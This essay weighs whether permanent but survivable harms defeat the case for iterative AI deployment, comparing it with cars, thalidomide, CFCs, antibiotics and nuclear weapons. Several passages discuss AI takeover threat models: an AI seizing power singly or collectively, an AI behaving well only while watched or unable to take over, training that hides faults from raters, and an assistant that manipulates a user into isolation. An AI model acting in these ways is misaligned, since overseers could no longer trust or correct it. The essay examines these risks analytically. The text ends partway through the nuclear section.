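# Do irreversible harms short of catastrophe defeat the case for iterative deployment of AI?

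## The argument for learning from limited failures, and the objection to it

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems of gradually increasing capability and using what happens with each one to make the next safer. The developer watches how a system fails and how people misuse it, fixes what it can, and then releases a stronger one. Supporters hope that developers and society will have years of practice with survivable failures before anyone builds a system whose failure would be a catastrophe. Catastrophe here means an outcome from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

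Critics accept much of this but object that some failures humanity survives still do permanent damage, and some of that damage may make a later catastrophe more likely. People could then learn more about AI from each round of deployment but still be in a worse position to face the next system.

The dispute is older than AI. In the 1970s the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the demand that a technology be free of risk before anyone tries it. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated a few days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) stood by his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He argued that people learn from errors, so a rule against error also prevents learning. The standard reply is that no amount of learning makes up for an irreversible disaster. The dispute over AI releases is largely about errors that fall between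 these positions because they are permanent but survivable.

### Five premises, four of them stated

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI contrasts two ways AI could develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. In a discontinuous world, AI goes from solving toy problems to transforming society in one leap. Developers can only practise for that moment, and they should treat today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to deserve. OpenAI cites its 2019 decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 as an example of this caution, though Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, argues in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of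 increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now holds the continuous view and concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

Written out as an argument, the case rests on five premises:

1. Capability rises gradually.
2. Early failures do limited damage.
3. Developers and society notice these failures and understand them.
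4. The fixes carry over to the next system.
5. Each failure leaves the world no worse placed to handle the next system.

If all five hold, releasing systems step by step is safer than withholding them until a very powerful one is ready. OpenAI's writings support the first four, with some hedging, and critics have challenged all four.

OpenAI counts the steady growth of AI's usefulness as an advantage for safety, because the world meets new abilities a little at a time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, answered in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that several releases already looked like jumps, among them GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He expects the most important jumps to come later, at points where existing safety methods stop working. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has since moved some way in his direction, writing in *An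 Alien Mind* that if development continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023. A jump doesn't defeat the argument by itself, but it does if the new system differs so much from the old one that experience with the old one no longer helps.

According to the 2025 statement, an AI with more power can do more harm, so early failures, when AI has less power, do limited damage. Two years earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI expressed the same idea as a hope that people would work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

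OpenAI has some evidence from its own practice that people notice failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures OpenAI's tests had missed, and that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The method succeeded here under conditions that suited it, since there were few users and OpenAI was watching closely and could cut off access.

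John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described less favourable conditions in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on people's ratings of its behaviour has a similar effect, since it removes the faults that raters can see and favours those they overlook. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run smoothly but caused harm that no laboratory trial could reveal and that took decades of large-scale use to appear. One commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth treats the loop as either working or broken. A training method can fix some problems while hiding others, the commenter argued, and what matters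 is whether the balance is good enough. This is a fair point, and it applies to each of the first four premises, since any of them can be partly true.

OpenAI hedges most on whether fixes carry over. In its 2025 statement, it acknowledged that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment because an AI may learn to behave well in the situations that training covers and still behave badly in unfamiliar ones, which more capable systems will meet more often. By September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It said this documentation will be hard to make rigorous partly because of "emergent complexity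 at each new level of AI capability," so a developer who expects that complexity can't rely on the previous system's record alone.

### The premise that usually goes unstated

The 2025 statement has no equivalent of the fifth premise, which may be called the recoverability premise. OpenAI lists both "painful setbacks for humanity" and irrecoverable loss among possible failures, but it does not ask whether a painful setback would change the odds of an irrecoverable loss. It came closest in 2023, when it said that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, for instance through empowering malicious actors or "accelerating an unsafe race", and that it would then change its plans significantly. Both effects could outlast the model that caused them. However, the company presented them as reasons it might one day stop, not as harms that might already be accumulating from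 earlier releases.

Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI assumes a release matters only through its direct effects. ChatGPT also drew money and attention into the field, and a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready influences what other developers do. Patching or retiring a model does not undo these effects. He still supports iterative deployment for present systems, with proper precautions, provided developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

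An example with invented numbers shows why the omission matters. Suppose the next AI system has a 5% chance of failing badly, and society has a 90% chance of containing such a failure. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5%. Now suppose releasing the current system teaches developers enough to cut the chance of failure to 4%, but also gives criminals a lasting new tool that lowers the chance of containment to 80%. The chance of catastrophe rises to 0.8%, even though capability increased gradually, the early harm was modest, everyone noticed it, and the fix carried over to the next system.

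The same arithmetic shows that the recoverability premise, as worded, is stronger than the argument needs. If containment had dropped only to 88%, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to 0.48%, and the release would have been worth it on this measure despite some permanent damage. An advocate of iterative deployment can therefore rely on a weaker premise, that what people learn from each round outweighs any permanent damage it does. This premise is far more plausible but much harder to check, because someone has to estimate both the learning and the damage.

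### The first critical try

Iterative deployment is in large part an answer to a claim that pessimists about alignment have long made, that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try. A critical try is the first use of a system whose failure nobody could survive or correct. Engineers can usually build a bad version, watch it break and build another, but they would not get another attempt after a bad version of an AI strong enough to disempower humanity. In 2023 OpenAI said it deployed weaker systems first to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

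Pessimists say that people can learn some things before the critical try, although opponents sometimes take them to deny this. They often compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers know the physics, test the craft in vacuum chambers and draw on earlier missions, but some probes still fail where nobody can repair them. Testing improves a probe's chances but doesn't make the launch repeatable.

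In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed the claim and pointed out that critical tries are common and mostly harmless. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Critical tries are alarming only when there is a real chance of failure. Carlsmith also notes that people can still learn from failures that are not existential, for example by catching an AI attempting to seize power and studying its methods. Humans also sometimes get a hard thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, by rehearsing in safer settings that resemble the real one closely enough. For him, a core part of the worry is whether safer settings can do this when the subject is a powerful AI. An AI that has no hope of taking over may behave well for that reason, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how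 a stronger successor would behave.

Carlsmith's account of when a critical try arises bears on whether failures are recoverable, as well as on whether people notice them and carry the lessons forward. He ties a critical try to the first point at which AI could take over if it tried. A single AI might be strong enough alone, a group of AIs might coordinate, or many AIs might grab power without coordinating, over a short or long period. Each possibility depends on the strength of the AI relative to the people, institutions and defences around it. He recommends keeping the world strong enough that no single system is ever able to take over. He also warns that a war, a natural disaster or a breakdown of social order could give many AIs an incentive to seize power at about the same time.

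The critical try therefore doesn't come at a fixed level of AI capability. Damage to the world's defences lowers that level, because people may no longer be able to contain a failure they could have contained five years earlier. In the slow scenario, where AIs gain power piecemeal over years, safety depends on people noticing and reversing each grab, so anything that permanently weakens their ability to do so matters a great deal.

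### Harms that pass and harms that stay

A sub-catastrophic harm is any harm, however serious, that leaves society able to keep functioning and respond. A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects soon enough to matter without unacceptable expense or sacrifice. A risk-raising harm is a sub-catastrophic, irreversible harm that also increases the chance of a later catastrophe.

Some harms can be undone, as when a shop charges a customer twice and refunds the money. Others are permanent but have no later effects, like the scar a cook keeps after burning a forearm on the oven. A third kind is permanent and makes further harm more likely. A runner who tears an ankle ligament that never fully tightens again is more likely to fall on uneven pavement from then on. The burn and the torn ligament might have looked equally bad on the day they happened. The objection to iterative deployment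 concerns the third kind of harm, so a long list of permanent injuries from AI would not support it unless some of them were of that kind.

Such harms can also be hard to see at the time. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works, its owner posts the plans online, and clean power spreads around the world. But the design can easily be converted into a bomb, which nobody thought to ask about. No one is hurt when the plans are released, and by the time people understand the mistake, they can't take the plans back.

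The definition also depends on the words "in the time that matters". A hillside forest may grow back in eighty years, but that doesn't help the village below it next winter. For AI, the time that matters is the interval before the next major system. If new systems arrive every few months, losing an institution that takes five years to rebuild counts as irreversible. Faster progress therefore makes some reversible harms irreversible, even though the harms themselves are no worse.

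### What it would mean to defeat the argument

To say that permanent harms "defeat" the case for iterative deployment could mean three quite different things.

It could mean that the argument is invalid, so its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. The invented numbers above show this for the four premises that OpenAI's writings support. This is a minor flaw, because adding the recoverability premise, or its weaker version, makes the argument valid. OpenAI was also explaining a policy, and readers expect such explanations to leave some assumptions unstated.

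A more serious objection is that the argument depends on a further condition that its advocates have not shown to be met. On this view, a developer who justifies a release by what it will teach must also give some reason to think it won't do lasting damage that outweighs the lessons. Mowshowitz makes a similar point when he remarks that it would be strange to respond to deep uncertainty about safety with an irreversible deployment. How strong the developer's reason must be depends on how common and how large risk-raising harms are.

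The argument might also be sound in general but fail for particular releases. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change or withdraw it, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published. Even if the two models had identical abilities and taught identical lessons, the recoverability premise could hold for the hosted model and fail for the open one. This objection has to be argued release by release, and it doesn't defeat the general policy.

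Anyone who objects to iterative deployment more broadly must explain why AI should face a stricter test than other inventions, since cars, drugs and the internet all did permanent harm and few people think the world should have refused them.

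## The case that permanent harms are an ordinary cost of technology

A defender of iterative deployment can start by arguing that permanent losses are ordinary. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that "because time is linear, any loss is, in a sense, irreversible." Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody will ever have the oil in the years when it would have flowed. Even when people can undo an act, they can't change the fact that it happened, so a couple who divorce will still have been married.

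Every technology has some permanent effects, and so does refusing one, so permanence alone can't be a reason to reject a technology. Sunstein concludes that a permanent change has to be large and for the worse before it justifies special precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but it doesn't call for a protective policy. He treats irreversibility as "a kind of amplifier" for a harm that is already serious. Similarly, American courts grant a preliminary injunction only where the threatened harm is serious as well as irreparable. Sunstein does think it is often worth paying to keep a choice open while information comes in, and he allows that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from anything money can measure.

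The defender then points to several past technologies that did serious and permanent harm. In each case, people learned from the harm and kept either the technology or the industry that made it.

### Cars, thalidomide and CFCs

Cars have the best records. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) lists deaths and distance driven for every year, and its annual counts add up to about four million deaths. Some of the years matter more than others:

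| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1937 | 270 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1961 | 737 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 3,132 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

At the 1921 rate, the traffic of 2024 would have killed about 790,000 people.

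The death rate had already fallen by four-fifths by 1961. Systematic work on road safety began only in the 1960s, according to CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a history by the US public health agency. The rate was rising again when Congress gave the federal government power to set standards for vehicles and highways in 1966. William Haddon, a physician who ran the new safety bureau, applied the methods of epidemiology, examining what the driver, the car and the road each contributed before, during and after a crash. Manufacturers fitted head rests, seat belts and energy-absorbing steering wheels, and road builders put up guardrails and poles that break away on impact.

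Haddon's bureau later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the agency's standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, with benefits worth $17.3 trillion against costs of roughly $1 trillion. An agency's estimate of the benefits of its own rules deserves some suspicion, but the benefits would have to be overstated about seventeenfold before the costs exceeded them. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimated fatality rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

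But learning to make driving safer was slow. Nearly 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads by the end of 1965. Cars had seat belts long before most people wore them, and as late as 1981 only about 11% did. Between 1921 and 1972, deaths per mile driven fell by more than 80%, but annual deaths quadrupled because people were driving 23 times as far.

Thalidomide caused harm much faster. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal found in 1957 that the drug worked as a sleeping aid with no apparent side effects, and by the end of the decade it was on sale in 46 countries. Doctors began recommending it for morning sickness. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, describes how the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz identified the drug as the cause of birth defects in 1961. He sent questionnaires to the parents of infants with deformities, and about a fifth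 of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked about the drug by name, half of the mothers said they had taken it. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had birth defects that doctors attributed to it, most commonly shortened, missing or extra limbs.

In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide without better safety data. But the company seeking to sell it had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors in what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, and seventeen babies were later reported to have deformities.

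Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) explains that until then, a company could sell a new drug if the agency failed to act within 60 days. The new law required the FDA's approval before any sale. It also required manufacturers to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked, to obtain informed consent from the people they tested it on, and to report serious side effects afterwards. Researchers found that thalidomide helped with a painful complication of leprosy, and in 1998 the FDA allowed its sale under a programme that makes patients take pregnancy tests and use contraception. Doctors now also prescribe it for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

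Thalidomide only partly supports the defender's case, because it is an example of successful withholding as well as of learning from harm. The children's injuries were permanent and the law was a real gain, but the United States learned mostly from damage done in other countries, and its own toll stayed low because one official held the drug back.

The damage done by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the best example of harm that takes a long time to mend. Manufacturers used CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances in refrigerators, air conditioners, firefighting foam and hairsprays. These substances thinned the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and the extra light raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts. A death from skin cancer is as irreversible as a death in a car crash. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since eliminated more than 99%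 of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*.

The ozone layer has been slower to recover. The farming news site AGCanada reported that a 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery has visibly begun. The World Meteorological Organization (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010.

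The ozone hole is expected to close in 2066, which makes it nearly permanent on the scale of a human life. But it did not stop diplomats from negotiating, chemists from developing substitutes or factories from switching to them. When many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, governments agreed to phase those down as well.

### What refusing a technology costs

Refusing a technology can also do permanent harm, which gives defenders of iterative deployment a separate argument. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) makes this argument against the strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation wherever a risk is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Sunstein objects that the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in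 drinking water may save lives, but they may also make public water so expensive that people switch to private wells with more arsenic. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones.

Sunstein suggests that people overlook these deaths partly because they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. The people a drug injures can be identified and can sue, but hardly anyone can point to a person whom a delayed drug would have saved.

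The 1962 law shows how hard such losses are to count. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Some of the thirty or so drugs a year that were no longer approved would have been useless, since the law was meant to keep useless drugs out, and others would have helped people. The approval figures can't separate the two groups, so they support the claim that caution caused losses but don't measure their size.

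One measured example for AI concerns labour productivity rather than lives. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a study which found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which translates into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. If developers had withheld these systems, the country would have lost roughly that much output and, as with Sunstein's oil, would not have recovered it later. The loss would have been real, but its size is poorly known, since the top of the range is seven times the bottom.

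The same essay has an example pointing the other way. Epic, which supplies hospitals with records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent success in testing came from cases doctors had already recognized. Hospitals that went without it probably lost little. Estimating the harm of withholding a technology therefore depends on knowing that it works, and people often find that out only by using it. A defender of iterative deployment will say that this is the whole reason to try things, preferably on a small scale.

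### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed version of the view that AI belongs in the same class as cars and drugs. They use "normal technology" to mean a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that will change society at the same pace as earlier tools. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have major effects.

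Their forecast of slow change depends on distinguishing three stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organizations then adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. This last stage has usually taken decades. Factory owners who installed electric motors saw little benefit until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. The gains appeared in productivity figures nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station.

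Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to be slower still. They looked at about fifty uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child mistreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because each round of real driving could be only a little more ambitious than the last. On their account, society gets time to adjust, and people learn from each failure before the next system reaches settings where it could do much damage.

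They prefer resilience to prediction because they think nobody can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophe, with no set of similar past events and no precise model of the risk to work from. They therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. By resilience they mean the capacity to take a shock and keep working, which they would build through incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warnings, more technical expertise in government and support for the free press. They put the main defences against misuse outside the AI model. The best protection against fraudulent email, for example, is filters and secure browsers, since a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive message from a thief's. For similar reasons they oppose most attempts to confine powerful AI to a few actors, and they treat races between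 companies as a familiar problem for regulators.

"AI as Normal Technology" lists serious harms short of catastrophe, including inequality, mass job losses in some occupations, concentrated power, the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophic risks, because they come from people and organizations using a stronger tool to pursue their own interests. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and upheaval in the same way. The paper says such risks are "unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious". Societies have come through this kind of damage before, and in the paper's account people remain in charge throughout.

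The argument is weakest on harms to a free press, working elections and dispersed power. A society uses these to notice and correct its mistakes, so harming them reduces resilience itself. The authors want governments to shore up the foundations of democracy that AI weakens. They say they are describing the most likely outcome, not a certainty, and they leave out military AI. They also concede that a company could become so large that its accidents would bring down much of civilization, though they see that primarily as a problem of concentrated power.

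By the end of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's description of what AI could do was already out of date. In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared to be modest. By 2026 OpenAI was describing an era of models that work on long tasks, and its chief scientist expected more jumps to come. This doesn't refute the pair's forecast, because they allow for sudden improvements in methods and deny only that the economy will absorb them suddenly. Their adoption figures end in August 2024, and two years is too short to disprove a forecast that covers decades. The warning sign they name is rapid adoption in high-stakes work, which could leave regulators too little time to act.

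Slow adoption has become a less reassuring sign of safety. A hospital has to retrain its staff before a faulty model can hurt many patients, but a criminal can misuse a model without that kind of delay. Developers are also exposed to their own systems before anyone else adopts them. The failures that OpenAI caught in internal use came before its systems had spread much, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that catching them at that stage shows the process is working.

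### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The argument from cars and drugs applies to AI only if each harm leaves the chance and size of later harms roughly unchanged, and the technology itself does not become more dangerous from one version to the next.

Cars meet both conditions well. A crash in Ohio doesn't make a crash in Texas more likely, and engineers can still study it afterward. The deaths are terrible, but because they are separate, their number stays fairly steady, and investigators can compare thousands of them to see which changes help. Newer cars are also safer than older ones, and no model of car, however bad, could kill the population of a city. Thalidomide was similar. The injuries did not spread from one child to another, and doctors could stop prescribing the drug once they knew it caused them. CFCs fit less neatly, because each year's emissions added to the damage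 from the last. Still, the damage did not reduce governments' ability to act, and the gases did not become more capable over time.

Many harms from AI fit this pattern. A chatbot's bad medical advice may injure someone permanently, but that injury is separate from the next one, and the developer can learn from it. If most of the harm from early releases is like this, the defender of iterative deployment is right that rejecting AI because some of its harms are permanent would be as strange as rejecting the car for the same reason. But harms from AI are not always separate. Thousands of businesses may run on one model, and a flaw in it would affect them all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale.

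The larger difficulty is that developers intend each AI system to be more capable than the last, which would also enable it to do more harm. Road deaths rose for half a century even as deaths per mile fell, because people drove so much more. With AI, the harm from each failure may rise as well as the number of chances to fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to inferring danger from capability. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change the world, and that people decide how much of it to give a system. An organization won't let a system control anything important until it has done well on smaller tasks, and a system that ignored traffic laws when sent to buy paperclips would soon be switched off. This argument depends on whether people stay this cautious when competitors are handing over more power, and whether good behaviour on small tasks is evidence about large ones.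 The comparison with cars doesn't help answer either question, because nobody ever had to worry that a car would behave well only during inspections.

Ordinary technologies sometimes wear down the protection they provide. Sunstein mentions crops engineered to resist pests, which can breed tougher pests and so leave later crops less protected. Farmers still plant them, and can reasonably do so because a country can survive a poor harvest while it looks for something better. Critics of iterative deployment fear the same loss of protection in AI, where the threat is also getting stronger.

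## The case that some permanent harms make later catastrophe more likely

Road deaths and thalidomide birth defects show how badly a technology hurt people, but critics of iterative deployment care about whether a harm leaves the world less likely to survive the next AI system. About 39,000 Americans died on the roads in 2024, and their deaths did not make a war or a pandemic harder to survive. If two nuclear powers let an arms-control treaty lapse, nobody dies that day, but the next crisis between them becomes more dangerous.

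On this view, a harm makes later catastrophe more likely if it weakens something people would need to contain the next dangerous system and lasts until that system arrives. It need not be large or permanent. Critics add that developers can't see this problem by checking releases one at a time. Suppose each of ten releases passes review because its damage is survivable, but each also leaves governments a little less able to act together. The world's defences will then be weakest when the tenth and strongest system arrives, even though no reviewer made an obvious mistake.

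### Existential risk factors

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord called this kind of cause an existential risk factor. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines the term as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it. Ord took the idea from global health. Researchers there sort illness by cause, such as cancer or heart disease, but they also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to many diseases without being one itself.

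Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and he guesses that eliminating great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), an interview about the book, he puts the combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes at about one in 10,000. On his figures, great-power war could add more than a hundred times as much risk as all natural causes, though he offers such numbers only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

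A war that doesn't kill everyone can still make a later catastrophe more likely. Governments that expect to fight each other spend heavily on new weapons, which someone may later use by accident, and they find it harder to agree on anything else, including how to prevent pandemics. Fear of war can also lead them to build better defences, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement.

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* suggests that the distinction between existential risks and risk factors may mean little. If war makes extinction more likely, then by the same arithmetic extinction makes it more likely that there was a war, and climate change could be both a risk and a risk factor. The arithmetic is right, so raising the probability of extinction isn't enough to make something a risk factor. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm, but breaking the barometer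 won't prevent the storm. Ord's comparison with smoking avoids this problem because it concerns what would change if the factor were removed.

### Damage that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, as well as through the single decisive event Ord has in mind. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

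Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, for example when one model's errors enter the data that other systems rely on. It spreads through the connections between systems and can grow as it spreads, because later systems build on the error or because its effects feed back to where it began. As disturbances from different sources combine, the whole system becomes less able to correct itself. Eventually a shock that it would once have absorbed pushes it into a different state. She allows for recoveries, and draws the path as a zigzag with a rising trend.

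She sets her illustration in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals break into networks through household devices. None of these problems is fatal. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust the news can't agree on what is happening, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack starts the final crisis, but nobody can stop it because of the earlier damage.

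In the decisive version of AI catastrophe, a single superintelligent system reaches almost everything at once, whereas in Kasirzadeh's version many systems, not necessarily superintelligent, each damage a few sectors. Her argument requires the accumulated damage to end in collapse. A critic of iterative deployment can make a weaker claim, that the damage lowers the chance of containing the next AI failure. That failure could then trigger a catastrophe even if it is the kind of accident that supporters expect society to survive and learn from.

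Kasirzadeh's claim about unrecoverable collapse is the hardest part of her argument to defend, because civilizations have fallen before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilization, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But countries recovered from the pandemic. Ord notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without causing its civilization to collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) covers accumulative risks, though it cites work that finds permanent collapse possible but extremely unlikely. It also describes "risk amplifiers", such as competitive pressure and coordination failures, which make every other AI risk more likely and more severe. This idea is close to Ord's and doesn't depend on collapse.

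Petr Jedlička makes the sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), complaining that feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse. People resist technologies that hurt them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters pressed in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Resistance can fail, and the loom-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, but a forecast that leaves out resistance treats the public as passive.

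Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, and these left the market better protected. Kasirzadeh doesn't deny that failures can be corrected like this, but she has no way yet of estimating whether corrections will outpace the damage. Jedlička isn't reassured by resistance either, since he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

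### When nobody notices the damage

Regulators could respond to the Flash Crash because everyone saw it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that many harms from everyday AI use will be much harder to see. They describe "trajectory neglect", in which people who worry about AI concentrate on vivid disasters and testers concentrate on single answers or identifiable incidents, so both underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use.

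In one hypothetical case, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and plausible, and none breaks a rule. Over many conversations, though, the assistant may learn which explanations this person accepts and keep supplying them, until other explanations become harder to consider. A tester who read any one reply would approve it. Even a researcher who followed the person for months would struggle to tell whether the assistant had isolated them or they were already isolated when they turned to it.

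Evidence from social media is suggestive. Users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. Among adolescents, the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some, negative for others and negligible for the rest, so an average can hide harm to some of them.

The evidence on AI is thinner. In one three-week study, repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI, which agrees with users too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their social lives. A four-week randomized study of chatbot use found no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who used the chatbot more did worse on some measures, but they chose how much to use it, so the study can't show that the chatbot was responsible. Li and colleagues treat these results as reasons to run longer studies and say that repeated use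 isn't necessarily harmful.

None of this evidence concerns catastrophe. It is more relevant to the premise that developers and society notice failures, because a release that produces no incidents may still have done damage. A critic who claims that this damage makes catastrophe more likely would also have to show that changes in individual users add up to the loss of something society needs in an emergency, such as people's willingness to believe a true warning.

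### Antibiotics and nuclear weapons

With antibiotics, the damage is easier to measure. A course of treatment kills susceptible bacteria, but any resistant ones survive and multiply, and the drug then works less well for later patients, including people who never took it. pharmaphorum's *WHO sounds alarm over rising tide of antibiotic resistance* reports that, according to World Health Organization monitoring, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics in 2023. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the combinations of drug and bacterium the agency tracks, by an average of 5% to 15% a year. At 15% a year, resistance doubles in five years. The agency linked about 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to antibiotic resistance.

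Antibiotic resistance resembles what critics fear from AI. Each prescription may be right for the patient, but the damage appears only in the total, and nobody can recall a resistant strain. Ord counts antibiotics among the reasons that natural pandemics are less dangerous than they once were, so resistance also weakens a general defence. Convincing fake recordings could have a similar effect. Each one fools a few people, but a public that has seen enough of them may stop believing genuine recordings too.

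However, bacteria that become resistant to one drug don't become more capable in general, and chemists can look for another drug. Health agencies also measure resistance every year, and doctors can slow it by prescribing less. The figures support using antibiotics sparingly, and few people would conclude from them that the world should have refused antibiotics. Sparing use is possible because people measure the damage and control the supply. To apply the same lesson, AI developers would need similar measurement and control.

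Nuclear weapons are a much better example of a lasting change in the risk of catastrophe. One country had them in 1945, and nine have them today, which makes 36 pairs that could fight each other. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, so the danger hasn't grown as fast as the number of pairs, but new nuclear powers can bring old rivalries with them, as India and Pakistan did.

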